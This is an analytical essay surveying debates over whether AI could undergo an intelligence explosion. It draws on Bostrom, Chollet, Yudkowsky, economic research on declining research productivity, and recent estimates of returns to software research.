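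The formula predicts nothing by itself, because we can fit it to any history of progress by choosing a suitable recalcitrance. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depended on a separate claim that recalcitrance could be low near the human level. For example, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb whole libraries, and its owners could move it to far more hardware. Both gains are plausible, but each is a one-off. Someone would still have to show that the machine could find new ways to improve once these were used up.

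Chalmers saw that the ability that improves itself may not be the ability people care about. Programming skill might explode while scientific skill lagged. He called how closely such abilities are linked a "substantive open question", but thought that a superb programmer could at least create other systems that were good at science. This argument works if building a good scientific AI is mainly a programming problem, but less well if the AI must also learn from experiments that nobody has done yet.

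### Logarithmic returns

Around the start of 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used computer chess to challenge the assumption of high returns on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing capacity and algorithm performance had both grown exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is similar, the speed of improvement would rise only with the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time T would grow roughly as T log T.

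Intelligence then keeps growing, but without an explosion. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, a machine takes 24 units of time to go from an intelligence of 10 to 100, another 147 to reach 1,000 and another 1,069 to reach 10,000. Under exponential growth, each step would take 2.3 units. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be rising almost as fast as intelligence.

Aaron's logarithmic case uses the same equation and sounds even gloomier. He found that intelligence had not even reached 17 after a million periods. But the total research done had by then passed 15 million, and that total is the quantity that follows Felten's equation. Felten would report an intelligence of 15 million where Aaron reports one below 17, so whether growth looks respectable or hopeless depends partly on which quantity we call intelligence.

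The chess evidence has a similar weakness. The Elo rating is logarithmic, so a steady rise in it reflects exponential growth in playing strength. Chess programs also do not design their successors, so the graph can't show how much a gain in design skill would help with the next design.

A commenter on Aaron's post questioned whether the third row of the table, where doubling the research doubles the intelligence, was really the optimistic extreme. Clever tricks often raise efficiency by a percentage of its current level. If each of a hundred tricks multiplies efficiency by 1.1, the system becomes nearly 14,000 times as efficient, compared with 11 times if each trick adds a tenth of the original efficiency. Aaron agreed that this made strong feedback more plausible.

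Felten said nobody could know whether machine design resembles chess. He found the resemblance very plausible, and argued that even the possibility cast doubt on Good's word "unquestionably". He was right about that, and right that people who predict an explosion have to explain why returns would be high.

He also argued that even if intelligence did explode, turning it into things people value might bring sharply diminishing returns. Computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but it had not made people ten billion times happier or healthier. Each doubling can help researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, yet health improves slowly.

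### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Felten saw machine design as a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more computing a problem needs as it gets larger. For many important problems, the work required by every known exact method can grow exponentially with the problem's size. Suppose a chess program must consider 30 replies to each move. Looking one move further ahead takes 30 times the work, so a computer a million times as fast can search only about four moves further. Programs can skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, which at best doubles the depth they can search with the same work, but the work still grows exponentially with depth.

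If minds are like this, each redesign could be much harder than the one before. Suppose the difficulty doubles each round while the machine's ability rises by 10 percent. Each round then takes 82 percent longer than the last, so progress soon becomes very slow.

The usual reply is that these results concern exact answers in the worst case, and an engineer can build a better AI without finding the best possible one. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route that visits many cities and returns to the start. But for ordinary distances, a fast method published in 1976 guarantees a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, and in practice programs usually get within a few percent.

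This reply refutes the claim that complexity theory rules out an explosion, but it doesn't show that improvement is easy. For some problems, even a rough approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer, and nobody has shown whether designing minds is one of them. Good approximations also leave little room for improvement. For example, if a route is within 2 percent of the shortest possible, no amount of intelligence can shorten it by more than 2 percent.

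A related objection fails more clearly. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length in his reply.

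Yudkowsky answered with the example of a simple rule that predicts the next coin toss from the tosses so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about two thirds. On a fair coin the rule does only slightly worse than always predicting 50%, but it learns the bias of any unfair coin. The average over all possible problems consists mostly of worlds without any pattern, where past tosses don't help predict the next one. Our world has many patterns, and one mind can be better than another at finding them in a very wide range of situations.

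### Minds, surroundings and the pace of science

Chollet argued mainly that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person of great potential who grows up in a jungle, without language or schooling, achieves little. Much of our thinking happens outside our brains, in books, computers and other people, so he compared improving one brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He thought civilisation as a whole would build superhuman AI, and that no single AI could then build a better one by itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, likewise distinguished an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

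Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that even the cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than other chimpanzees, yet humans have walked on the Moon. All human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences among them tell us little about what a very different mind could do. I think this reply refutes the claim that human genius is an upper limit, but it doesn't show how much a greater intelligence could achieve.

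Yudkowsky's favourite example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. In three days of playing Go against itself, the program surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries, so accumulated culture is not always necessary. But Go is an unusually favourable case. The program knew the exact rules, could play millions of games on a computer, and always knew who had won, while a biologist has none of these advantages. People designed AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the program did not involve recursive self-improvement.

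Chollet's other argument was about science, which he thought was the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Chollet (2012), *The Singularity is not coming*, had estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He concluded that discoveries get exponentially harder, so exponential effort produces only linear progress.

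He supported this with a simulation in which each of 100 possible discoveries had a random importance and required a random amount of resources. Researchers took turns, each using the same amount of resources on the most valuable discoveries left. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then modelled a self-improving AI whose discoveries shrink exponentially in value. Its progress falls towards zero unless its computing power grows exponentially.

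But his own figures do not show an exponential decline. The second researcher's contribution is 61 percent smaller than the first's, while the third's is only 21 percent smaller than the second's. If total impact instead grew with the square root of effort, the second researcher would add about 330 points and the third about 255, which is close to what he found. An AI with square-root returns makes steady progress on fixed hardware, as in the second row of the table, rather than stalling early. The pool of 100 discoveries would still run out, as would any finite pool, but the simulation doesn't measure how large the real one is.

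Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had advanced linearly in recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a machine could copy another machine's knowledge. He disputed the wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, citing the world economy, which has done so for a long time. This is a fair counterexample, but the economy's supply of people and capital has also grown, so its record doesn't show what knowledge could do by itself.

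In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but thought science was speeding up because it keeps producing its own tools. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics has helped engineers build computers. Neither Barak nor Chollet offered a measure of scientific progress, so they could see different trends in the same century.

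In an interview on the AI Podcast, Chollet accepted that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but he expected each acceleration to turn some other part of the system into a bottleneck. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. Both sides could agree that people sometimes get around bottlenecks, but neither had an estimate of how quickly a machine would do so.

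### No measured returns

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed, as an open problem, that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve and say which historical observations would prove that curve wrong. Five years later the two sides were still arguing mainly from apes, chess, economic growth and the history of physics, none of which involves an AI improving its own design. They had no measurements of how much harder each improvement to an AI makes the next one, or of how much each improvement adds to the AI's ability to do research.

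Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had an experiment to support his view of what limits progress in AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, and that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up the existing research at most fivefold. His guesses correspond to average elasticities of about 0.57 for thinking speed and at most 0.23 for computing speed.

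## 1995 to 2023: Whether ideas run out

While AI theorists argued from the examples of apes and chess, economists were measuring how much more research each new improvement takes than the last. They studied people working on chips, crops and medicines, so their evidence can't settle how quickly an AI would improve itself. But it shows what happened when a research workforce became much larger, which matters because the hope of practically unlimited ideas relies on an enormous workforce of machines.

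### Why steady effort gives slowing growth

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published an influential model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the United States had about five times as many scientists and engineers in research and development in the late 1980s as in 1950, yet its economy was growing no faster. In Romer's model, a fivefold increase in researchers would have raised growth of 2 percent a year to 10 percent.

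Jones proposed a more general equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, such as two laboratories racing to the same discovery, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68 percent if λ is 0.75.

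The exponent β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Its role is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances. Romer's model is the special case where β is 0 and λ is 1.

If the number of researchers stays constant, Jones's equation becomes the growth equation with p = 1 − β, and any positive β rules out even exponential growth. Suppose β is 1 and technology at first improves by 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200, because the researchers add the same amount every year to an ever larger total. If β were 0.5, they would add more each year than the year before, but the growth rate would still fall. So when economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that a one percent improvement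 takes more work, though the number of discoveries may still be rising.

Growth can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. L^λ must then grow as fast as A^β, which gives

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

For example, if λ is 1 and β is 3, a research workforce that grows by 4.5 percent a year sustains technological growth of 1.5 percent a year. Once the workforce stops growing, progress slows.

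In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones argued that the United States had benefited from this kind of expansion. For more than 50 years it grew substantially faster than its long-run rate, because people became better educated, the economy made better use of its resources, and research took up a growing share of effort worldwide. None of these gains can continue forever, so he thought growth could slow markedly. He also saw two forces that might counter the slowdown. One was the entry into research of many talented people who had been kept out by underdevelopment in China and India or by barriers against women. The other was AI that helps or replaces researchers, in which case L would rise with A and growth could even accelerate.

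### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in particular industries as well as in the whole economy. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends the equivalent of 1,000 such salaries therefore counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if some of the money pays for equipment.

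The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. Research productivity therefore halved about every ten years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found declines in the other fields it covered.

| Field | What counts as progress | Fall in research productivity |
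|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Percentage growth in yield per acre | About 5 percent a year |
| Cancers and heart disease | Years of life saved | 1.2-fold to 25-fold, depending on the disease |
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Percentage growth in total factor productivity | 41-fold |

Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The last row implies that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy calls it striking that improvements keep taking more research across such varied fields.

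The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips was spread over about 20 doublings, as the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold. Each doubling therefore raised the number of researchers required by only about 15 percent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, which means that each doubling of technology raises the number of researchers required eightfold. Fields evidently differ a great deal in how quickly improvement gets harder, so we can't assume that the economy's figure holds for AI research.

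### What counts as one idea

The size of these falls depends on what we count as an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues showed this with the chip data in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast with only 18 times as many researchers. Both definitions fit the same transistor counts, so we can't use those counts to decide which is right.

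Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that theirs was "just a convenient definition" and wrote that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might in some ways be a more accurate title. In a *Should-Read* post about the paper, the think tank Equitable Growth also questioned why this definition should be the benchmark.

The percentage definition is the useful one for the dispute about speed, because an intelligence explosion requires the percentage growth rate to rise. But it is a poor guide to whether people are running out of ideas. Chip designers in 2014 added far more transistors each year than their predecessors had ever put on a chip, so it would be odd to say they had almost no ideas left.

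Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues measured progress differently in different fields. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy had risen in roughly a straight line. Crop yields had also risen in a straight line, but they used percentage growth for those. If we measure progress in life expectancy by percentage growth, research productivity fell 1.9-fold. If we instead assume that each extra year of life takes several times as many ideas as the year before, productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

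Guzey and colleagues conclude that anyone who defines ideas to fit the past trend will always find a steady flow of them. Measured productivity then falls whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is really advancing. This is a good reason not to compare the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips with the 25-fold fall for a disease. Whatever the definition, though, the research workforce grew several times larger while progress stayed on its old trend. Life expectancy in the United States even rose more slowly after 1950 (0.18 years per year) than before (0.38). Anyone who expects a much larger workforce to speed up progress in proportion has to explain why that did not happen here.

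The economy-wide figure has a different weakness, because total factor productivity is a rough measure of invention. Guzey and colleagues observe that it fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982. In those years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields by 16 percent and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Recessions lower the measure even when technology is improving, and it largely misses free services. When people switched from a printed encyclopaedia to Wikipedia, they got a much larger reference work, but sales of the printed one disappeared from the statistics.

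Even so, mismeasurement would have to be enormous to account for the whole decline. If American researchers had been as productive in the 2000s as in the 1930s, technology would have been improving 41 times as fast as measured. Measured growth of 1 percent a year would really have been 41 percent. The statistics surely miss a lot of growth, but it is hard to believe they miss that much.

The number of researchers is uncertain too. In a second estimate for chips, Bloom and colleagues left out research unrelated to semiconductors, which reduced the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the increase would be 4-fold if half the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. They calculate that it would disappear if talented engineers had also left for software, lowering the typical chip researcher from the 99.75th percentile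 of ability to the 99.25th.

They offered this as a hypothetical, and consider it implausible that the required number of researchers really stayed constant. But the point about talent matters for AI, because a human workforce may get less able on average as it expands, since the best people join first, whereas the thousandth copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from the way people recruit researchers, and that part would not carry over to AI.

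All the case studies leave out new fields. Nicholas Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that progress in any single area obviously slows down at some point, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. An economist who studied vacuum tubes in the 1930s could have measured falling returns correctly and still missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues used economy-wide data to account for new fields, so they had to rely on total factor productivity. Guzey and colleagues think nobody knows whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. They are right about ideas in the ordinary sense of the word, but there is fairly strong evidence that steady percentage growth has taken more and more researchers.

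### More combinations than anyone can test

New fields often come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations is huge. Jones (2022), in slides for *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a well-known observation that the possible mixtures from a child's chemistry set outnumber the atoms in the universe. If the set has 100 chemicals and a child can add each one in any of ten amounts, including none, there are 10^100 possible mixtures, compared with about 10^80 atoms.

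Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this abundance in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, researchers pair existing ideas, and some pairs produce useful new ideas that can be paired in turn. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred is useful, the first round adds about 50 ideas, and these make thousands of new pairs with one another and with the original hundred. After four rounds there are about 600 ideas, and after seven, about two million. The number of ideas grows faster than any exponential.

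This is probably the best argument that ideas will never run out, but the calculation assumes that someone tests every pair. The seventh round alone requires about 200 million tests. If researchers can test only 5,000 pairs a year, they gain 50 useful ideas a year, no matter how many more pairs are available. The total rises in a straight line, so its percentage growth rate falls. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth may be our capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, because there are soon far too many possible ideas to exploit.

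An AI could greatly raise this capacity when tests consist of calculation or reasoning, but much less when they require physical trials. More candidate ideas also help only if they differ from one another, and AI systems asked for many ideas tend to repeat themselves.

### Keeping the best of many tries

Weitzman's model is about the number of ideas, while Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) focuses more on their quality. Kortum modelled research as drawing candidates at random from a pool and keeping the best one so far. The pool never runs out, but a new candidate is useful only if it is better than all the earlier ones.

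Improvements then become rarer however good the pool is. After 1,000 draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in 1,001, because each of the 1,001 candidates is equally likely to be the best. Researchers need about 1,000 more draws for an even chance of beating the record. The first 1,000 draws produce an average of about 7.5 records, and the first million produce only about 14.

How much each record improves on the last depends on how quickly candidates become rarer as their quality rises, which statisticians call the shape of the distribution's upper tail. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that links the quality of the best candidate to the number of candidates examined and the shape of this tail. Roughly, the best of n candidates is as good as the level that only one candidate in n exceeds. We can use this rule to work out what a machine would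 gain by examining 1,000 times as many candidates as people do.

The table compares three pools. In one, quality is spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 100. Another has an exponential tail. The share of its candidates better than x is e^(−x), so the best of n has a quality of about ln n. The last has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2. The share better than x is 1/x², so the best of n has a quality of about √n.

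| Pool | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million | Best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 100 | 99.9 | 99.9999 | 99.9999999 |
| Exponential tail | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto tail, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

Suppose that people have examined 1,000 candidates and the machine examines a million. With a ceiling, it gains about 0.1 percent.

With an exponential tail, the machine gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, each time the number of candidates rises a thousandfold. The first thousandfold increase therefore doubles the quality of the best find, and the next raises it by only 50%.

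With the Pareto tail, the best find becomes about 32 times better, and each further thousandfold increase multiplies it by 32 again. Algorithms sometimes improve by leaps this large. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, became widely known in 1965. For a signal of a million points, it takes about 50,000 times fewer steps than the direct method. But nobody has since found a general method that improves on it by a similar factor, so one large leap is not evidence that another will follow.

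A thousandfold increase in candidates makes the best find only 4 times as good with a Pareto exponent of 5, and only twice as good with an exponent of 10. The apparent size of a gain also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. If we measure quality by the natural logarithm of a product's value, a gain of 6.9 units means the value has risen a thousandfold.

### From random draws back to Jones's equation

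Kortum's model also offers an explanation for the pattern that Bloom and colleagues measured. Let n be the total number of draws so far and α the Pareto exponent, so that the best technology found is A = n^(1/α). If each of L researchers makes one draw per period, n grows by L per period, and

dA/dt = (1/α) L A^(1−α)

This is Jones's 1995 equation with λ = 1 and β = α. Ideas get harder to find only because the best one so far gets harder to beat. On this interpretation, the economy-wide β of about 3 corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 3. If machines did 1,000 times as much research as people have done in all of history, technology would become about ten times as productive. That would transform living standards, but the gain would be modest relative to the increase in research.

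The best find improves even more slowly when the quality of ideas has an exponential tail. If the number of draws grows exponentially, the quality of the best find rises by only a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Kortum therefore needed a Pareto tail to explain steady exponential growth.

Jones showed that combinations can replace the Pareto tail. If a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69 units, to the quality of the best one. Ten new ingredients multiply the number of recipes by 1,024 and add about 6.9 units, the same gain the machine got from examining 1,000 times as many candidates. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, even though very good recipes are extremely rare.

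This works only if the number of recipes people examine keeps pace with the number that exist. With 300 ingredients there are about 10^90 recipes, so no machine could examine them one at a time. A machine would need theories that rule out vast groups of recipes at once. Without such theories, testing would again limit useful invention, as in Weitzman's model, however many combinations exist.

Real researchers, however, do not draw at random. A chemist rejects most possible molecules without making them, and a more intelligent machine would presumably reject bad candidates more accurately. If it could discard 999 out of every 1,000 candidates without a test and never lose the best one, it would do as well as a researcher who ran 1,000 times as many tests. This would save a great deal of time or money where tests are slow or expensive. But the machine would still gain only what the table shows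 for 1,000 times as many candidates, and if their quality has a ceiling, better judgement would not raise it.

A discovery that opens up a new pool of candidates can do more than further searching of the old one. No amount of searching through designs for vacuum tubes would have turned up a transistor, which came from research on the physics of solids. Kortum and Jones take the pool as given, so their models don't cover how often a new one appears or whether a more intelligent researcher would find it sooner. Greater intelligence could be worth much more than these models imply if such discoveries mostly take deeper understanding, or much less if they mostly depend on new instruments and unexpected laboratory results.

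## 2023 to 2025: Whether better software alone could sustain the loop

Under Jones's equation, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential progress if ideas get harder to find. An automated AI laboratory might escape this limit, because more efficient software would let it run more AI researchers on the same computers. From 2023, several researchers used the equation to study whether this workforce would grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

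The approach goes back to Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, AI becomes more capable as "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. More capable AI then takes over more of the research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson also discussed a "software-only singularity", in which the software half of this loop keeps accelerating on its own. Later work concentrated on that case.

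### Adding the workforce to Jones's equation

The new step is to let the number of researchers depend on efficiency. If a laboratory has a quantity of computing power C and its software has efficiency A, then, in suitable units, it can run

L = CA

AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is just a constant, and we are back at the growth equation with

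p = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed human workforce, p was 1 − β. The extra λ comes from the feedback. When software gets one percent more efficient, the laboratory has one percent more researchers, and they speed up progress by λ percent. The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it by β percent. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

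Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a laboratory that starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other. The table continues both versions to the tenth doubling.

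| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if they triple | Time | Papers needed if they rise by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 10th | 512 | 39,366 | 6.4 years | 77 | 4.6 days |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. If the number of papers triples, r is 0.63, and the first ten doublings take about 19 years. If the number of papers rises by half, r is 1.71, and the first ten doublings take seven and a half months. If the doublings never stopped, the faster version would reach infinity after eight months. With λ = 1, the growth exponents are 0.42 for the slower version and 1.42 for the faster one.

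Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while before it slows. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think the most advanced AI improves roughly this fast today, with the help of new chips and rising budgets. If r were 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

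The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time. Progress at a laboratory whose AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work could therefore accelerate slowly even if r is above the threshold.

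### What past software progress implies

We can estimate r before anyone automates AI research, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. If the research effort in a field doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is about 2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated r this way for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

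Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. They measured progress by converting its gains in Elo rating from 2013 to 2024 into gains in efficiency, and they measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's testing platform. They estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be slightly above 1.

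The estimate for chess also depends heavily on the method. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing one by the other gives an r of 2.4, which would put chess software far above the threshold. This shortcut works when both quantities are growing exponentially at a steady rate, but Stockfish's progress was uneven and included a large jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

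The definition of research effort also matters. Tests take computing time, so the chess estimate is better evidence about the returns to running experiments than about the returns to hiring researchers. An automated laboratory could have a thousand times as many researchers without being able to run a thousand times as many tests.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had much less data. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject, and used a single figure for how quickly efficiency had doubled.

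| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
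| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but every range except the one for SAT solvers includes values below 1. The SAT solver estimate is based on some of the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

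The ranges are also likely to be too narrow, because they depend on the number of authors being a good measure of research effort. In computer vision, the shortcut gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. If the research effort that mattered had doubled every eight months, perhaps because researchers also had better equipment, r would be about 0.9. The number of people who publish on a subject may also grow much faster or slower than the small group whose work advances it.

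Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem when they reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the American economy. The number of researchers and the level of technology both rose so steadily that it is nearly impossible to tell whether one caused the other. The 67 yearly observations contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones would. A standard statistical test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. It would be strange if research had no effect on technology, so the data are probably too smooth to reveal it. The chess data did pass this statistical test, although people may also have run more tests when progress looked promising.

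### From past returns to an automated laboratory

Eth and Davidson started from these estimates and gave most weight to computer vision, the field they considered most relevant to advanced AI. They reported that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI had found returns at least as high for language models. As a rough check, they compared two annual rates: a typical improvement in algorithms of 28 percent, and growth of about 7 percent in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an r of about 4, which they advised readers to treat with great caution.

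Eth and Davidson then raised the vision estimate for two reasons. It covers only the efficiency of training, but developers also improve AI systems after training, for example by giving them tools or making them produce text faster. They thought these gains, which multiply with those from better training, could raise r by up to a factor of two. Better software can also give AI new abilities that the efficiency figures largely miss, and they thought this might double r again. Their best guess for r after these adjustments was between about 1 and 4.

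But researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, which let them run more and larger experiments. The growth also gave them new, easy problems, because nobody had yet designed algorithms for machines that large. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have neither advantage, so Eth and Davidson cut their guess to between about 0.5 and 2.

This final range is mostly a matter of judgement. The measured value of 1.4 is only 40 percent above the threshold of 1, while each upward adjustment could double it and the correction for fixed chips cuts it roughly in half. Someone who accepted every measurement but judged the adjustments slightly differently could easily end up below 1. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion from software alone was "at least decently likely", but that nobody could be confident either way. Their estimate of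 its likelihood depends heavily on whether the gains missing from the efficiency data are as large as they suppose.

Most of these studies measure how efficiently an AI can be trained. Strictly speaking, A in L = CA should be how efficiently it can be run, because the model requires a laboratory to run more researchers on the same chips. The two often improve together. OpenAI found that by 2017, image-recognition systems needed one eighteenth of the computing power to run that they had needed in 2012 for the same results, so their efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. But if a developer uses gains in training efficiency to build a more capable system, the efficiency figures don't measure how much more research that system does.

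### Training each new model from scratch

The example with the papers assumes that a laboratory can use each improvement immediately. Many improvements help only after developers train a new model, and training the most powerful models has taken large data centres several months. If each generation can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, faster researchers would spend most of their time waiting for training to finish.

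In the faster version of the example, the tenth doubling takes less than five days of research. If every doubling also required a two-month training run, there could be at most six doublings a year, a 64-fold improvement. Growth would still be very fast, but it would be exponential at best, because the doublings could not keep getting faster.

Eth and Davidson reply that training can get shorter too. Suppose that better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A laboratory could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model in the same two months. Or it could cut the training time to a third, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If it keeps doing this, the runs take 60, 20, 7 days and so on, for a total of about 90 days.

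One objection is that a laboratory can't use the same software gains both to shorten training and to improve its researchers. In the faster version of the example, suppose the laboratory uses about a fifth of each doubling (on a logarithmic scale) to shorten its training runs and the rest to enlarge its workforce. Research and training then both take 13 percent less time with each doubling, while research alone took 25 percent less before. If the first training run takes two months and research stops during training, the equation reaches infinity after about 30 months instead of eight.

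In this simple model, retraining delays the explosion but does not prevent it, as Eth and Davidson also expect. The threshold stays at r = 1 because a laboratory slightly above it needs to shorten its training runs only slightly each time. But the argument holds only if runs can keep getting shorter indefinitely and short runs produce models as good as the efficiency figures suggest.

Developers may also be able to avoid some of the retraining by giving an existing model better instructions and tools, training it briefly on particular skills or modifying parts of it directly. Eth and Davidson add that the length of a training run is partly a business decision. If a model would be out of date within weeks, its developer would have a strong reason to finish training sooner. Adjusting an existing model would certainly help for a time, but it is unclear whether this could sustain many doublings,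 since a model's basic abilities come mostly from long training.

### How far software could go

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there, because fixed hardware limits how good software can get. At that limit r would be zero, since more research wouldn't improve the software. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think the limit is just above human level. They expect that training the first AI able to automate its own development will take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so software could improve a great deal just by matching the brain's efficiency.

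Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden estimated the size of the whole explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated it many times with different values for the initial jump in speed, the returns to research and the distance to the limits. They assumed that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

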